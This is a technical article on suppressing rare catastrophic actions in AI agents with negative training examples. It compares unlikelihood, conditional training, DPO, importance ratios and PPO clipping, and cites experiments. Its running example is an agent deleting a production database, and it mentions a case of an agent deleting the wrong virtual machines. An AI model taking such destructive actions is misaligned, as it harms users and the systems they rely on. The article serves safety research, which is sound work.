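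In Jiang and colleagues' tests with a small GPT-2 model, repeated four-word sequences fell from 50.9 to 14.4 percent with both versions of unlikelihood. At a learning rate ten times higher, the second version produced long runs of ungrammatical repetition. Welleck and colleagues had reached 4.2 percent with GPT-2, so the result seems to depend heavily on the settings. Jiang and colleagues' alternative compares the bad token's logit directly with the correct token's and has no gradient on the other tokens' logits. It cut repetition to 0.8 percent, but the model became much worse at predicting short passages.

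Unlikelihood can also damage harmless text that resembles the bad examples. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) added Reddit posts that a filter had rejected as toxic to the last stage of training a 1-billion-parameter model. They applied unlikelihood to the toxic sentences in one version, and in another they set the loss on them to zero, so that the model read them without learning to write them. Both versions recognised toxicity better and generated less of it than a model trained normally on the same posts.

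On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with the zero loss. The researchers also had to limit unlikelihood to sentences that were definitely toxic, because applying it to doubtful ones slightly degraded the model. For an agent, the harmless actions most similar to a catastrophic deletion are the routine deletions that users ask for. A zero loss would not disrupt those, but it would not lower the probability of the catastrophic deletion either.

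### Labelling bad text instead

Conditional training avoids negative gradients. The developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text and trains the model to imitate all the text. When the model is used, the software supplies the "good" marker, so the model should produce the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditional training with unlikelihood and several other methods. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding leaks of personal data, and writing Python that follows a style guide. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and offered one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks.

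Unlikelihood reduced toxicity substantially but had only a slight effect on personal data and code style. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. It also consistently scored lowest on a test of writing working programs, which is a concern for coding agents. Removing bad examples worked better than conditional training for code style, so conditional training wasn't best on every task.

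Conditional training also worked better when it began earlier. On personal data, it scored 0.0013 (lower is better) when Korbak and colleagues used it from the start of pretraining, and 0.0018 when they introduced it halfway through. Developers of agents usually start from a pretrained model, so they may get less from the method.

Labels alone may not suppress a very rare action. When the model trains on cleaning a cache after the "good" marker, the gradient on the deletion's logit is again just p, or one in a million. The labelled transcripts also make deletion more likely after the "bad" marker. Any real benefit must come from the model generalising the contrast between the markers. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues object that such training still teaches the model to generate the bad behaviour, which an attacker could bring back by manipulating the marker, especially if the model's weights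 are public.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a related idea on a much larger, 120-billion-parameter model. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only when that token is present. They then trained it to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

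The model that had read the documents misbehaved at an average rate of 0.17 across six tests of broader misbehaviour, compared with 0.41 for a model that had the same instructions in the last stage but had never read the documents. On new questions like those in the training data, it gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21 instead of 0.49. The benefit was not reliable in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, which explicitly instructs the model to give harmful advice during training and omits the instruction afterwards, worked at least as well.

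The separation was also incomplete. Prompts that resembled those in the dangerous-advice training brought back more of the bad behaviour, even without the token. An agent trained on labelled deletion transcripts could have the same problem whenever a real server's logs resemble those in the transcripts.

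## What does a preference pair teach when the rejected action is one the agent would not produce?

A preference pair is two responses to the same context, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the agent with the full disk, a developer could write a rejected response that deletes the production database and a chosen response that asks the user what to do. Unlike a penalty on the deletion alone, the pair includes a safe alternative. But the standard loss for such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, and training can widen that gap without making the safe response more likely.

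### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from a common form of reinforcement learning. The policy π should earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference model π_ref, so training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this is

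π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Solving for the reward instead gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people compare things. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response w to response l at σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

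L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))].

The quantity m is the margin. A training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β σ(−m) [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)].

The two terms in the bracket raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair and shrinks as the margin m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

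Before the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As with NPO, the weight depends only on how the policy has changed since then, so even a response the agent would never write gets the full initial push, which is 0.05 when β = 0.1. For the one-in-a-million deletion, this is 50,000 times the push from the unlikelihood loss on the whole action.

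This situation rarely arises in the original recipe, which samples both responses from the reference model. With two samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million deletion would appear in about one prompt out of 500,000. When the pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. This brings the model closer to the safe responses, but it does not make a deletion written for the dataset resemble the model's own output.

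### When the pair stops teaching

Suppose that training with β = 0.1 lowers the log-probability of the rejected trajectory by 60 and leaves the chosen one's unchanged. The margin is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the weight σ(−6) is about 0.0025, or one two-hundredth of its starting value. The pair has almost stopped affecting the model, but the safe action is no more likely than before. Other combinations of changes in the two log-probabilities give the same margin.

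| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +10 | −50 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | −60 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| −20 | −80 | 6 | 0.0025 |

If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20, the response becomes about 485 million times less likely, yet the loss is as low as if its log-probability had risen by 10.

A long trajectory's log-probability can fall by 60 through small changes to many tokens. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, the fall is 0.2 per token, so each token keeps about 82 percent of its probability. The weight would drop to 0.0025 even if the token that selects the production database had changed no more than the tokens around it.

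*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem that sending the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the loss, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. Raising the chosen response's probability can often add little to the margin. If the safe response is a short action with a probability of 0.5, making it certain adds only 0.07, and the rest has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. In that case, it does no harm if the chosen response's probability doesn't rise.

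In the simplest model, where each action has its own logit, the pair makes the safe action more likely. The terms for all the other actions cancel in the bracket, so the chosen logit rises, the rejected logit falls by the same amount and no other logit moves. When the margin reaches 0.5, the agent with the full disk asks the user in 55 percent of uses instead of 9 percent, and its rate of deletions has fallen from one in a million to about four in a hundred million. The weight is still 0.38 at that point, so further training would produce an agent that asks almost every time, which is a nuisance, but the safe action becomes more likely at every step. It can become less likely only if the two responses share parameters.

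### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Write g(w) and g(l) for the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l) with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step changes log π(w) in proportion to

‖g(w)‖² − g(w)·g(l).

The squared length is how much the chosen response gains from its own half of the pair, and the inner product is the side effect on the chosen response of pushing the rejected one down. When the inner product is larger than the squared length, the chosen response loses probability.

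Tokens the agent already favours tend to have small gradients and improbable tokens large ones, so training against an unlikely rejected response risks making the chosen response less likely too. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 10, and the cosine between them is 0.2. Pushing the chosen response up raises its log-probability by 1 unit, but pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 units, so the chosen response becomes less likely overall. If the gradients were orthogonal, pushing the rejected response down would not have this effect, however improbable that response was.

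In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and derived a score, CHES, that predicts it. The score is the expression above with its sign reversed and each gradient replaced by the sum of the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes while reading a response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

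Displacement can occur with a single pair of one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

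A toy example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favour "Yes". Suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). The pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1) because the negation they share cancels. The inner product with this direction is 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains most. A separate update to the word vectors favours "No", and the result depends on which effect is larger.

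The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate two responses to unsafe requests, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made them comply with more unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

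These pairs were on-policy, so displacement can occur without off-policy data. In the same experiment, human-labeled pairs from a mix of other models caused no displacement. This is mildly encouraging for written examples of catastrophic actions, since asking the user a question and deleting a database at least have very different outcomes. Whether the model's internal vectors also differ depends on how much text the two trajectories share.

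### Probability that goes outside the data

The probability taken from the rejected response may end up on a response that appears in no pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only pair prefers the first to the second. A policy that gives the first response 0.1, the second 0 and the unseen third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach that policy, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps the third response at zero. The example shows only that the DPO loss permits this outcome, since a softmax never assigns exactly zero and gradient descent may reach a different policy.

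Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response that the pairs did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs with safety labels. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6 percent to only 55.4 percent. The share reached 71.8 percent when they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses. When the model generated new responses itself and a reward model labelled them, the share reached 99.9 percent after three rounds. PPO reached 99.5 percent and gave much more helpful answers.

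Xu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs that came with CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 percent of the test problems after supervised training and 22.4 percent after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote meaningless snippets. The same could happen to a coding agent trained on collected failures, although the experiment used the standard DPO loss, without the fixes that other researchers have proposed.

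DPO and PPO differ in more than the source of their data, so the comparison leaves the cause uncertain. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separately varied whether the responses were fresh samples from the model and whether the loss lowered the probability of any response. Each feature helped when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. It helped more to combine them by sampling several responses, ranking them with a reward model and applying DPO to the resulting pairs. When the best responses were already likely, all the methods did about equally well.

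An agent that almost never deletes a database is closer to the latter situation, because its good behaviour is already common. The combined method would also have no deletion to rank last, because fresh samples would not contain one.

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked whether training made the chosen response more likely. In a small simulated problem, its probability rose when there were few prompts and fell when there were many. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. In Mistral 7B, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected response fell. The researchers attribute the difference to Mistral's larger capacity and to its data, which paired answers from models of unequal ability and so contained more distinct responses.

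### How the two halves act over a whole run

The gradient expression describes one step, and the balance may change over a run. Wang and colleagues studied this with endpoint probing, their test of whether an update makes the fully trained model's responses more likely. If L_end is the average of −log π over those responses, the score at each checkpoint is

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

for the chosen half of the loss and, separately, for the rejected half. A positive score means that the half moves the model towards its final responses.

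Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and first tested it on new prompts from the same dataset. There, the chosen half of the pairs accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half moved the model towards those responses early in training while the rejected half moved it away, and later the two exchanged roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift. Removing the rejected half early or the chosen half late lowered the model's win rate, so each half was useful even while it moved the model away from its final responses. Wang and colleagues interpret this opposition as regularisation, which keeps training from going too far in one direction.

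In PPO and GRPO, by contrast, the negative updates opposed the final responses throughout and largely offset the positive updates, which may keep the model exploring alternatives. Wang and colleagues then built a version of DPO that shifts emphasis from the chosen response to the rejected one as training proceeds, and it beat standard DPO on a test of general helpfulness.

None of these runs used written catastrophes as rejected actions, so the timing may not carry over. If it does, the rejected actions would have their main effect on unfamiliar prompts late in training, when many pairs already have large margins and little weight.

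### Which rejected responses the theory asks for

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, worked out which rejected responses would lead DPO to a given target policy π*. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and that the dataset is large enough to cover every possible response. DPO then recovers π* if the rejected responses come from the distribution

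π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β.

The first factor is the reference model's probability, so most rejected responses should be ones that model would plausibly write. The second factor gives more weight to responses that the target policy should produce less often.

The tilt is weak for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the target cuts the probability of the deletion from one in a million to one in a billion and changes nothing else. With β = 0.1, the ratio of 1,000 becomes 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so about two in a million rejected responses should be deletions. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would most likely contain none.

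Used in reverse, the formula gives deletion a target probability of about 10^−46 if a developer fills 1 percent of the rejected side with written deletions. In real datasets, deletions appear only on the rejected side, so no positive probability, however low, minimises the loss.

A developer may not object to a target probability of 10^−46 for a catastrophe, and the theorem does not show that training on rejected actions the agent would almost never produce does harm. But the theorem guarantees that DPO leads to the intended policy for every action only when the rejected responses follow the ideal distribution and the other assumptions hold. If the rejected responses are instead deletions written for a finite dataset, the guarantee no longer covers how often the agent asks, cleans a cache or carries out a deletion the user wants.

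Won and colleagues also view displacement more favourably. Preferences about general helpfulness combine many criteria, and learning them may require the model to spread its probability more widely, leaving less for the chosen responses. They tested a variant of DPO that raises the probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one or holding it steady. On two datasets, models trained this way mostly followed instructions less well than those trained with ordinary DPO, but answered factual questions better. If the chosen response becomes less likely, it therefore makes sense to check where the probability went before trying to prevent the fall.

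### What the repairs fix

The most common fix adds a supervised term, −α log π(w), which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals. Cho and colleagues point out that its strength, α, is hard to set. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term initially pushes the chosen response up 20 times as strongly as DPO does, and it keeps pushing after the pair's DPO weight has vanished. In Cho and colleagues' analysis of one pair, values of α up to 0.1 did not fix the original problem, while a value of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. A related method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability, but lowering the probability of the rejected response alone can still minimise its loss.

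Keeping the chosen response about as likely as before does not protect the model's other outputs. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B in eight runs on 647 preference pairs about financial filings, with a supervised term in the loss. In 200 of the pairs, the rejected response was a tool call with the right arguments but the wrong tool. The probability of the chosen responses changed little, and at least 96 percent of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. The loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens, so at the final margin of about 7, each rejected token had become, on average, about 1.2 million times less likely.

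Yuan then tested the model on sorting queries into five categories, a task none of the pairs covered, and accuracy fell from 93.8 to 63.6 percent. Accuracy on tool calls, which the pairs did cover, fell from 98.8 to 95.2 percent. In most of the new errors, the model used the right tool with the wrong company's stock symbol. The same kind of error in a deletion command could delete the wrong thing. Yuan did not run a control without the supervised term, so it is unclear which part of the loss caused the damage. The experiment was also limited to one small model, with only 0.034 percent of its parameters trained.

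Another fix, proposed by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *DPO-Shift*, is to multiply the rejected log-ratio in the margin by a factor f between 0 and 1. They prove that this makes the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would whenever g(w)·g(l) is positive, as it was for 71 percent of the test pairs they examined. It also usually narrows the gap between the two responses, so they recommend values of f close to 1. The factor slows the saturation described above but does not stop it. With f = 0.75, the rejected trajectory's log-ratio has to fall by 80 instead of 60 to bring the margin to 6, and this can still happen without the safe action becoming more likely.

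Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the rejected response can add to the margin. It replaces π(l) in the margin with the mixture λπ(l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(l), which cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(l). With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, so any further increase has to come from the chosen response. They prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, which here is half.

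The same limit weakens the penalty on a catastrophic action. Once the deletion's probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the mixture has cut the push on it to about 9 percent of what plain DPO would apply at the same weight. Bounded-DPO therefore suits a developer who wants to make the action moderately less likely while keeping the safe response intact, but it is poorly suited to reducing an action's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion.

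Filtering changes the training data rather than the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. Xu and colleagues used a simpler filter on SafeRLHF, dropping pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. The share of safe answers rose from 71.8 to 95.8 percent, but removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model much less helpful.

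A similarity filter would probably keep a pair in which one action deletes a database and the other asks the user a question. It might remove a pair in which one action deletes the volume the user named and the other deletes a different volume, because the two calls differ in only one argument. But that argument can determine whether the action is permitted or harmful, as it did in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol and the virtual machines.

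## Why do importance ratios and clipping cancel negative examples from other sources?

Instead of using pairs, a developer can add a bad trajectory to ordinary reinforcement learning as an extra rollout with a low reward. Suppose a weaker model deleted the production database while trying to free disk space, and the developer mixes that attempt with the trained agent's own rollouts. Standard algorithms multiply each example's effect by the importance ratio, which is the agent's probability of the action divided by the probability under the model that took it. For an action the agent almost never takes, this ratio is close to zero, and the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO reduces the remaining effect to exactly zero.

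### Reweighting another model's data

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the agent's average reward over its own behaviour. Rollouts from another policy μ contain too many of some actions and too few of others. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio π(a)/μ(a), where π is the agent's policy:

Σ μ(a) × (π(a)/μ(a)) × r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a).

The left side is an average over the other model's actions, and the right side is the average the agent would get from its own actions. The same weight applies to the gradient, so an example with advantage A contributes (π(a)/μ(a)) A ∇log π(a).

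If the weaker model deletes the database with probability 0.2 and the agent does so with probability 0.000001, the importance ratio for a deletion is 0.000005. With an advantage of −101, as in the earlier example, each deletion in the data lowers the agent's logit for deleting by about 0.0005. One in five of the weaker model's attempts contains a deletion, so the average decrease per attempt is about 0.0001, the same as the expected decrease from the agent's own rollouts. Training on the weaker model's data therefore lowers the logit in nearly every batch instead of once in a million attempts, but the average decrease is no larger.

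Without normalisation or clipping, a larger penalty would help, because the deletion is now in the data. A reward of −200,000 would offset the ratio and give a push of about 1. But GRPO's normalisation caps a single bad rollout's advantage at −2.65 in a group of eight, and PPO's clipping makes the size of the penalty irrelevant.

### The four cases of PPO

For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

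where ρ is the importance ratio, ε is usually 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. GRPO applies the same formula but gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The table works through the four cases with advantages of 1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Weight on the gradient of log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | min(2, 1.2) = 1.2 | 0 |
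| +1 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | min(−2, −1.2) = −2 | −2 |

Where the weight is zero, the objective doesn't depend on the model. PPO stops raising the probability of a good action once it has doubled since the agent sampled the action, and stops lowering the probability of a bad action once it has halved. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still corrects it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that the formula ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

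This reasoning assumes that an earlier copy of the same policy generated the data, so the ratio started at 1. For the weaker model's deletion, the ratio starts at 0.000005. The formula gives the same result whether a ratio is low because of earlier training or because a different model generated the data. Since the advantage is negative and the ratio is far below 0.8, the gradient is zero at the first update, and it stays zero unless some other change makes the deletion at least 160,000 times more likely.

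The rest of the weaker model's trajectory can still affect the agent. Suppose the weaker model checked the disk usage before deleting anything. It gave this step a probability of 0.3 and the agent gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 3. GRPO applies the trajectory's negative advantage to every token, so it discourages this sensible step with three times the usual weight but does not discourage the deletion.

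PPO's clipping range suits small differences between policies. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) compared the token probabilities that a fast text-generation program and a higher-precision reference program computed from the same weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ratio between them differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5 percent of sampled tokens. Rounding alone can therefore use up a quarter of the clipping range, and the gap between two different models is much larger.

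### Using the agent's own probability as the denominator

The developer can avoid the tiny ratio by ignoring who wrote the deletion and dividing by the agent's own probability at the start of the round. The ratio then begins at 1, and training pushes the deletion's probability down at full strength. Once that probability has fallen by 20 percent, from 0.000001 to 0.0000008, the ratio reaches 0.8 and clipping stops the push. In ten million uses, the expected number of deletions would fall from ten to eight.

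The deletion's probability can fall further, because clipping takes effect only after the ratio has left the range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself, and is not a safety guarantee. A step of size 1 would cut the deletion's probability to about a sixth before clipping had any effect. If the software applies the rule to each token separately, three uncertain tokens in a tool call can each lose 20 percent, which roughly halves the probability of the whole call.

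The push also starts again in the next round, when the software computes a new denominator. If each round cuts an example's probability by 20 percent, an example that the developer includes every time would become a thousand times less likely after 31 rounds. But the ratio no longer corrects for the source of the data. The developer is in effect minimising log p a little each round, with no lower bound and the same squeezing of the agent's other actions.

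### Why long trajectories make the ratio smaller

An agent's trajectory can run to thousands of tokens, and its importance ratio is the product of all the token ratios. When another model wrote the text, the average log-ratio per token is negative, and its size equals the KL divergence from that model to the agent. If the divergence is 0.1 per token, the log-ratio after 300 tokens is typically about −30, and the ratio is about one in ten trillion. Almost every trajectory from another model therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, whether it is good or bad. The ratio still averages 1, but only because rare trajectories have enormous ratios, which make the gradient erratic.

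For this reason, practical systems usually weight each token by its own ratio, as *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) explains. This is an approximation because it ignores how likely the agent was to reach the point where the token occurs. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) shows that the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. In its experiments, training with single-token ratios on rollouts two steps old was unstable and sometimes collapsed. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cumulative product is unbiased and varies less than the ratio of the whole response.

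The cumulative ratio is a more accurate correction, but it makes the problem worse for a catastrophic action. A deletion usually comes near the end of a trajectory, after the agent has inspected the server, so its cumulative ratio multiplies together the ratios of nearly all the trajectory's tokens, including its own ratio of 0.000005.

Rare tokens can lose their influence on training even when the data come from a recent version of the same model. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tracked gradients while GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With fresh data, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability ones. As the data became more off-policy, clipping removed most of the contribution from low-probability tokens, and high-probability tokens dominated the gradient.

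### The dilemma behind TOPR

Leaving the ratio out creates the opposite problem, because negative examples can then push the policy without limit. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each trajectory's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a fixed dataset with rewards of 1 and −1, the good examples pull the policy towards the data, and this pull has a natural endpoint. The bad examples keep pushing it away, and the objective is unbounded because log-probability has no lower limit. On-policy training avoids this because a trajectory that has become improbable rarely appears in the next batch.

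Their algorithm, TOPR, uses the ratio only for bad examples and never lets it exceed 1. For trajectories τ sampled from μ, the update is

Σ R(τ) ∇log π(τ) over good τ + Σ min(π(τ)/μ(τ), 1) R(τ) ∇log π(τ) over bad τ.

Good trajectories keep their full weight, so the model can learn a good solution it rarely produces, while bad trajectories lose weight as the model stops producing them. Le Roux and colleagues describe several methods by the lower and upper limits each places on the weight. The last column shows the result of applying each method's limits to the weaker model's deletion, treated as a single action.

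| Method | Limits for good examples | Limits for bad examples | Objective bounded? | Weight on the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Yes | 0 |
| REINFORCE without ratios | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No | 1 |
| REINFORCE with full ratios | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | Yes | 0.000005 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.000005 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.000005 |

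Only one method in the table gives the deletion a substantial weight, and it is also the only one with an unbounded objective. Adding a small minimum weight to the other methods would not solve this. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any lower limit above zero on the weight of bad examples makes the objective unbounded.

"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" compares the methods on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school arithmetic problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training questions, and the model was then trained with each method for one pass over the labelled solutions. REINFORCE without ratios improved the model at first, but by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. PPO made little progress because most examples soon left the clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy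 on a single attempt.

The bad examples contributed to these gains, since training on correct solutions alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model. TOPR performed best when correct solutions made up an effective 10 to 20 percent of the data. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to check solutions written by a larger model, and the share of its verdicts that the software could not parse fell from 34.2 to 0.9 percent. Negative examples can therefore almost eliminate a fault, but this fault was present in about a third of the outputs before training.

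### Where fading helps and where it fails

Fading is sensible for reasoning errors. If a model makes a particular algebra mistake in 10 percent of its solutions and training cuts this to 1 percent, TOPR gives the mistake a tenth of its original weight. This does little harm, because the remaining cases lower accuracy by at most one percentage point and the model's other mistakes now matter more. An error that occurs once in a million solutions has no measurable effect on the score.

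The developer wants to make an already rare catastrophic action much rarer. Doing so hardly changes the agent's average behaviour, which TOPR's weight follows. For the weaker model's deletion, that weight is already 0.000005 before training starts.

Dividing by the agent's own starting probability would restore the initial push here too, but the push would fade as the action became rarer. In the disk-space example, making the action a thousand times rarer would take about 500 updates with a step size of 1 on the logits, compared with four when the weight stays at 1. This version of TOPR closely resembles NPO with β = 1, because NPO's weight also shrinks roughly in proportion to p/p_ref.

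We have little direct evidence on negative examples from other sources. In all their experiments, Le Roux and colleagues trained on data from the model as it stood at the start of the round, except that they trained the solution checker on a larger model's solutions. They suggest trying other sources, but note that this "poses numerical challenges".

### Rules that drop the foreign example

Several later methods restrict negative examples even more than PPO does. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) used a rule called SoLS to train an 8-billion-parameter agent to operate Android phone apps. SoLS always updates on actions with a positive advantage, but updates on the others only when the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. They reason that lowering the probability of a bad action raises that of other tokens, many of which make no sense as phone commands. The agent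 also keeps a memory of earlier steps for reuse, which stores only successes.

SoLS completed 51.3 percent of 80 tasks, compared with 32.1 percent for a version with the same memory but no cut-off for negative examples. This is good evidence that unrestricted negative updates can damage an agent that uses tools. However, with the cut-off, the weaker model's deletion would have no effect on training, because the deletion's importance ratio is far outside the allowed range.

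In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) adjust the clipping limits at every update until good examples contribute at least a set share of the objective. Raising the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.9, for instance, would stop training from lowering a bad token's probability further once it had fallen 10 percent. They also tried lowering the limit, which lets in more of the improbable bad tokens. The model performed worse, and its outputs lost variety faster. The data were older rollouts from the same model, so a deletion from another source would be a more extreme case of the improbable tokens that did harm here.

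PPO and GRPO place no limit on the weight when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, which is why GRPO could discourage the disk-usage check with a weight of 3. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) aims to fix this by clipping the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage. This removes the gradient whenever the ratio leaves the clipping range in either direction.

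In their tests on three sets of competition problems, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 53.3 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 49.7 percent after training with GRPO and 55.3 percent after training with their method instead. For an agent trained on the weaker model's trajectory, the method would protect the sensible steps before the deletion, but the deletion itself would still get no gradient.

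### Rules that keep it

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view of improbable bad tokens and argues that a model trained with clipping has to sample similar bad solutions repeatedly before it can correct them. Its method, gradient-preserving clipping, gives a bad token a weight of 0.8 instead of zero whenever its ratio falls below 0.8. The weaker model's deletion would therefore get a weight of 0.8, 160,000 times its importance ratio.

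That weight never shrinks, so repeated training on the deletion would keep squeezing the probabilities of the agent's other actions, as REINFORCE without ratios does. Su and colleagues observed stable training and better results than with ordinary clipping, but they trained on the model's own recent solutions to mathematics problems. Their final model also trained on its correct answers with a supervised loss, which helps keep a policy stable. A developer who applied the rule to catastrophic examples from other sources would need a similar way to stabilize the policy, and would need to remove each example once its probability fell to a set target.

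Xi and colleagues found that more improbable negatives did harm, which seems to contradict this result. The two experiments used different models, data and weights, so they do not settle whether the extra negatives help. Neither included an action that the model almost never took.

A deletion from another source can also still affect training because of how a method averages the ratio. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open agent for programming and other computer work that learned from more than a million trajectories. Its reinforcement learning follows TOPR, which gives good examples full weight and caps the ratio for bad ones at 1. However, ROME's training divides each trajectory into chunks, which usually end in a tool call, and uses the geometric mean of a chunk's token ratios instead of their product.

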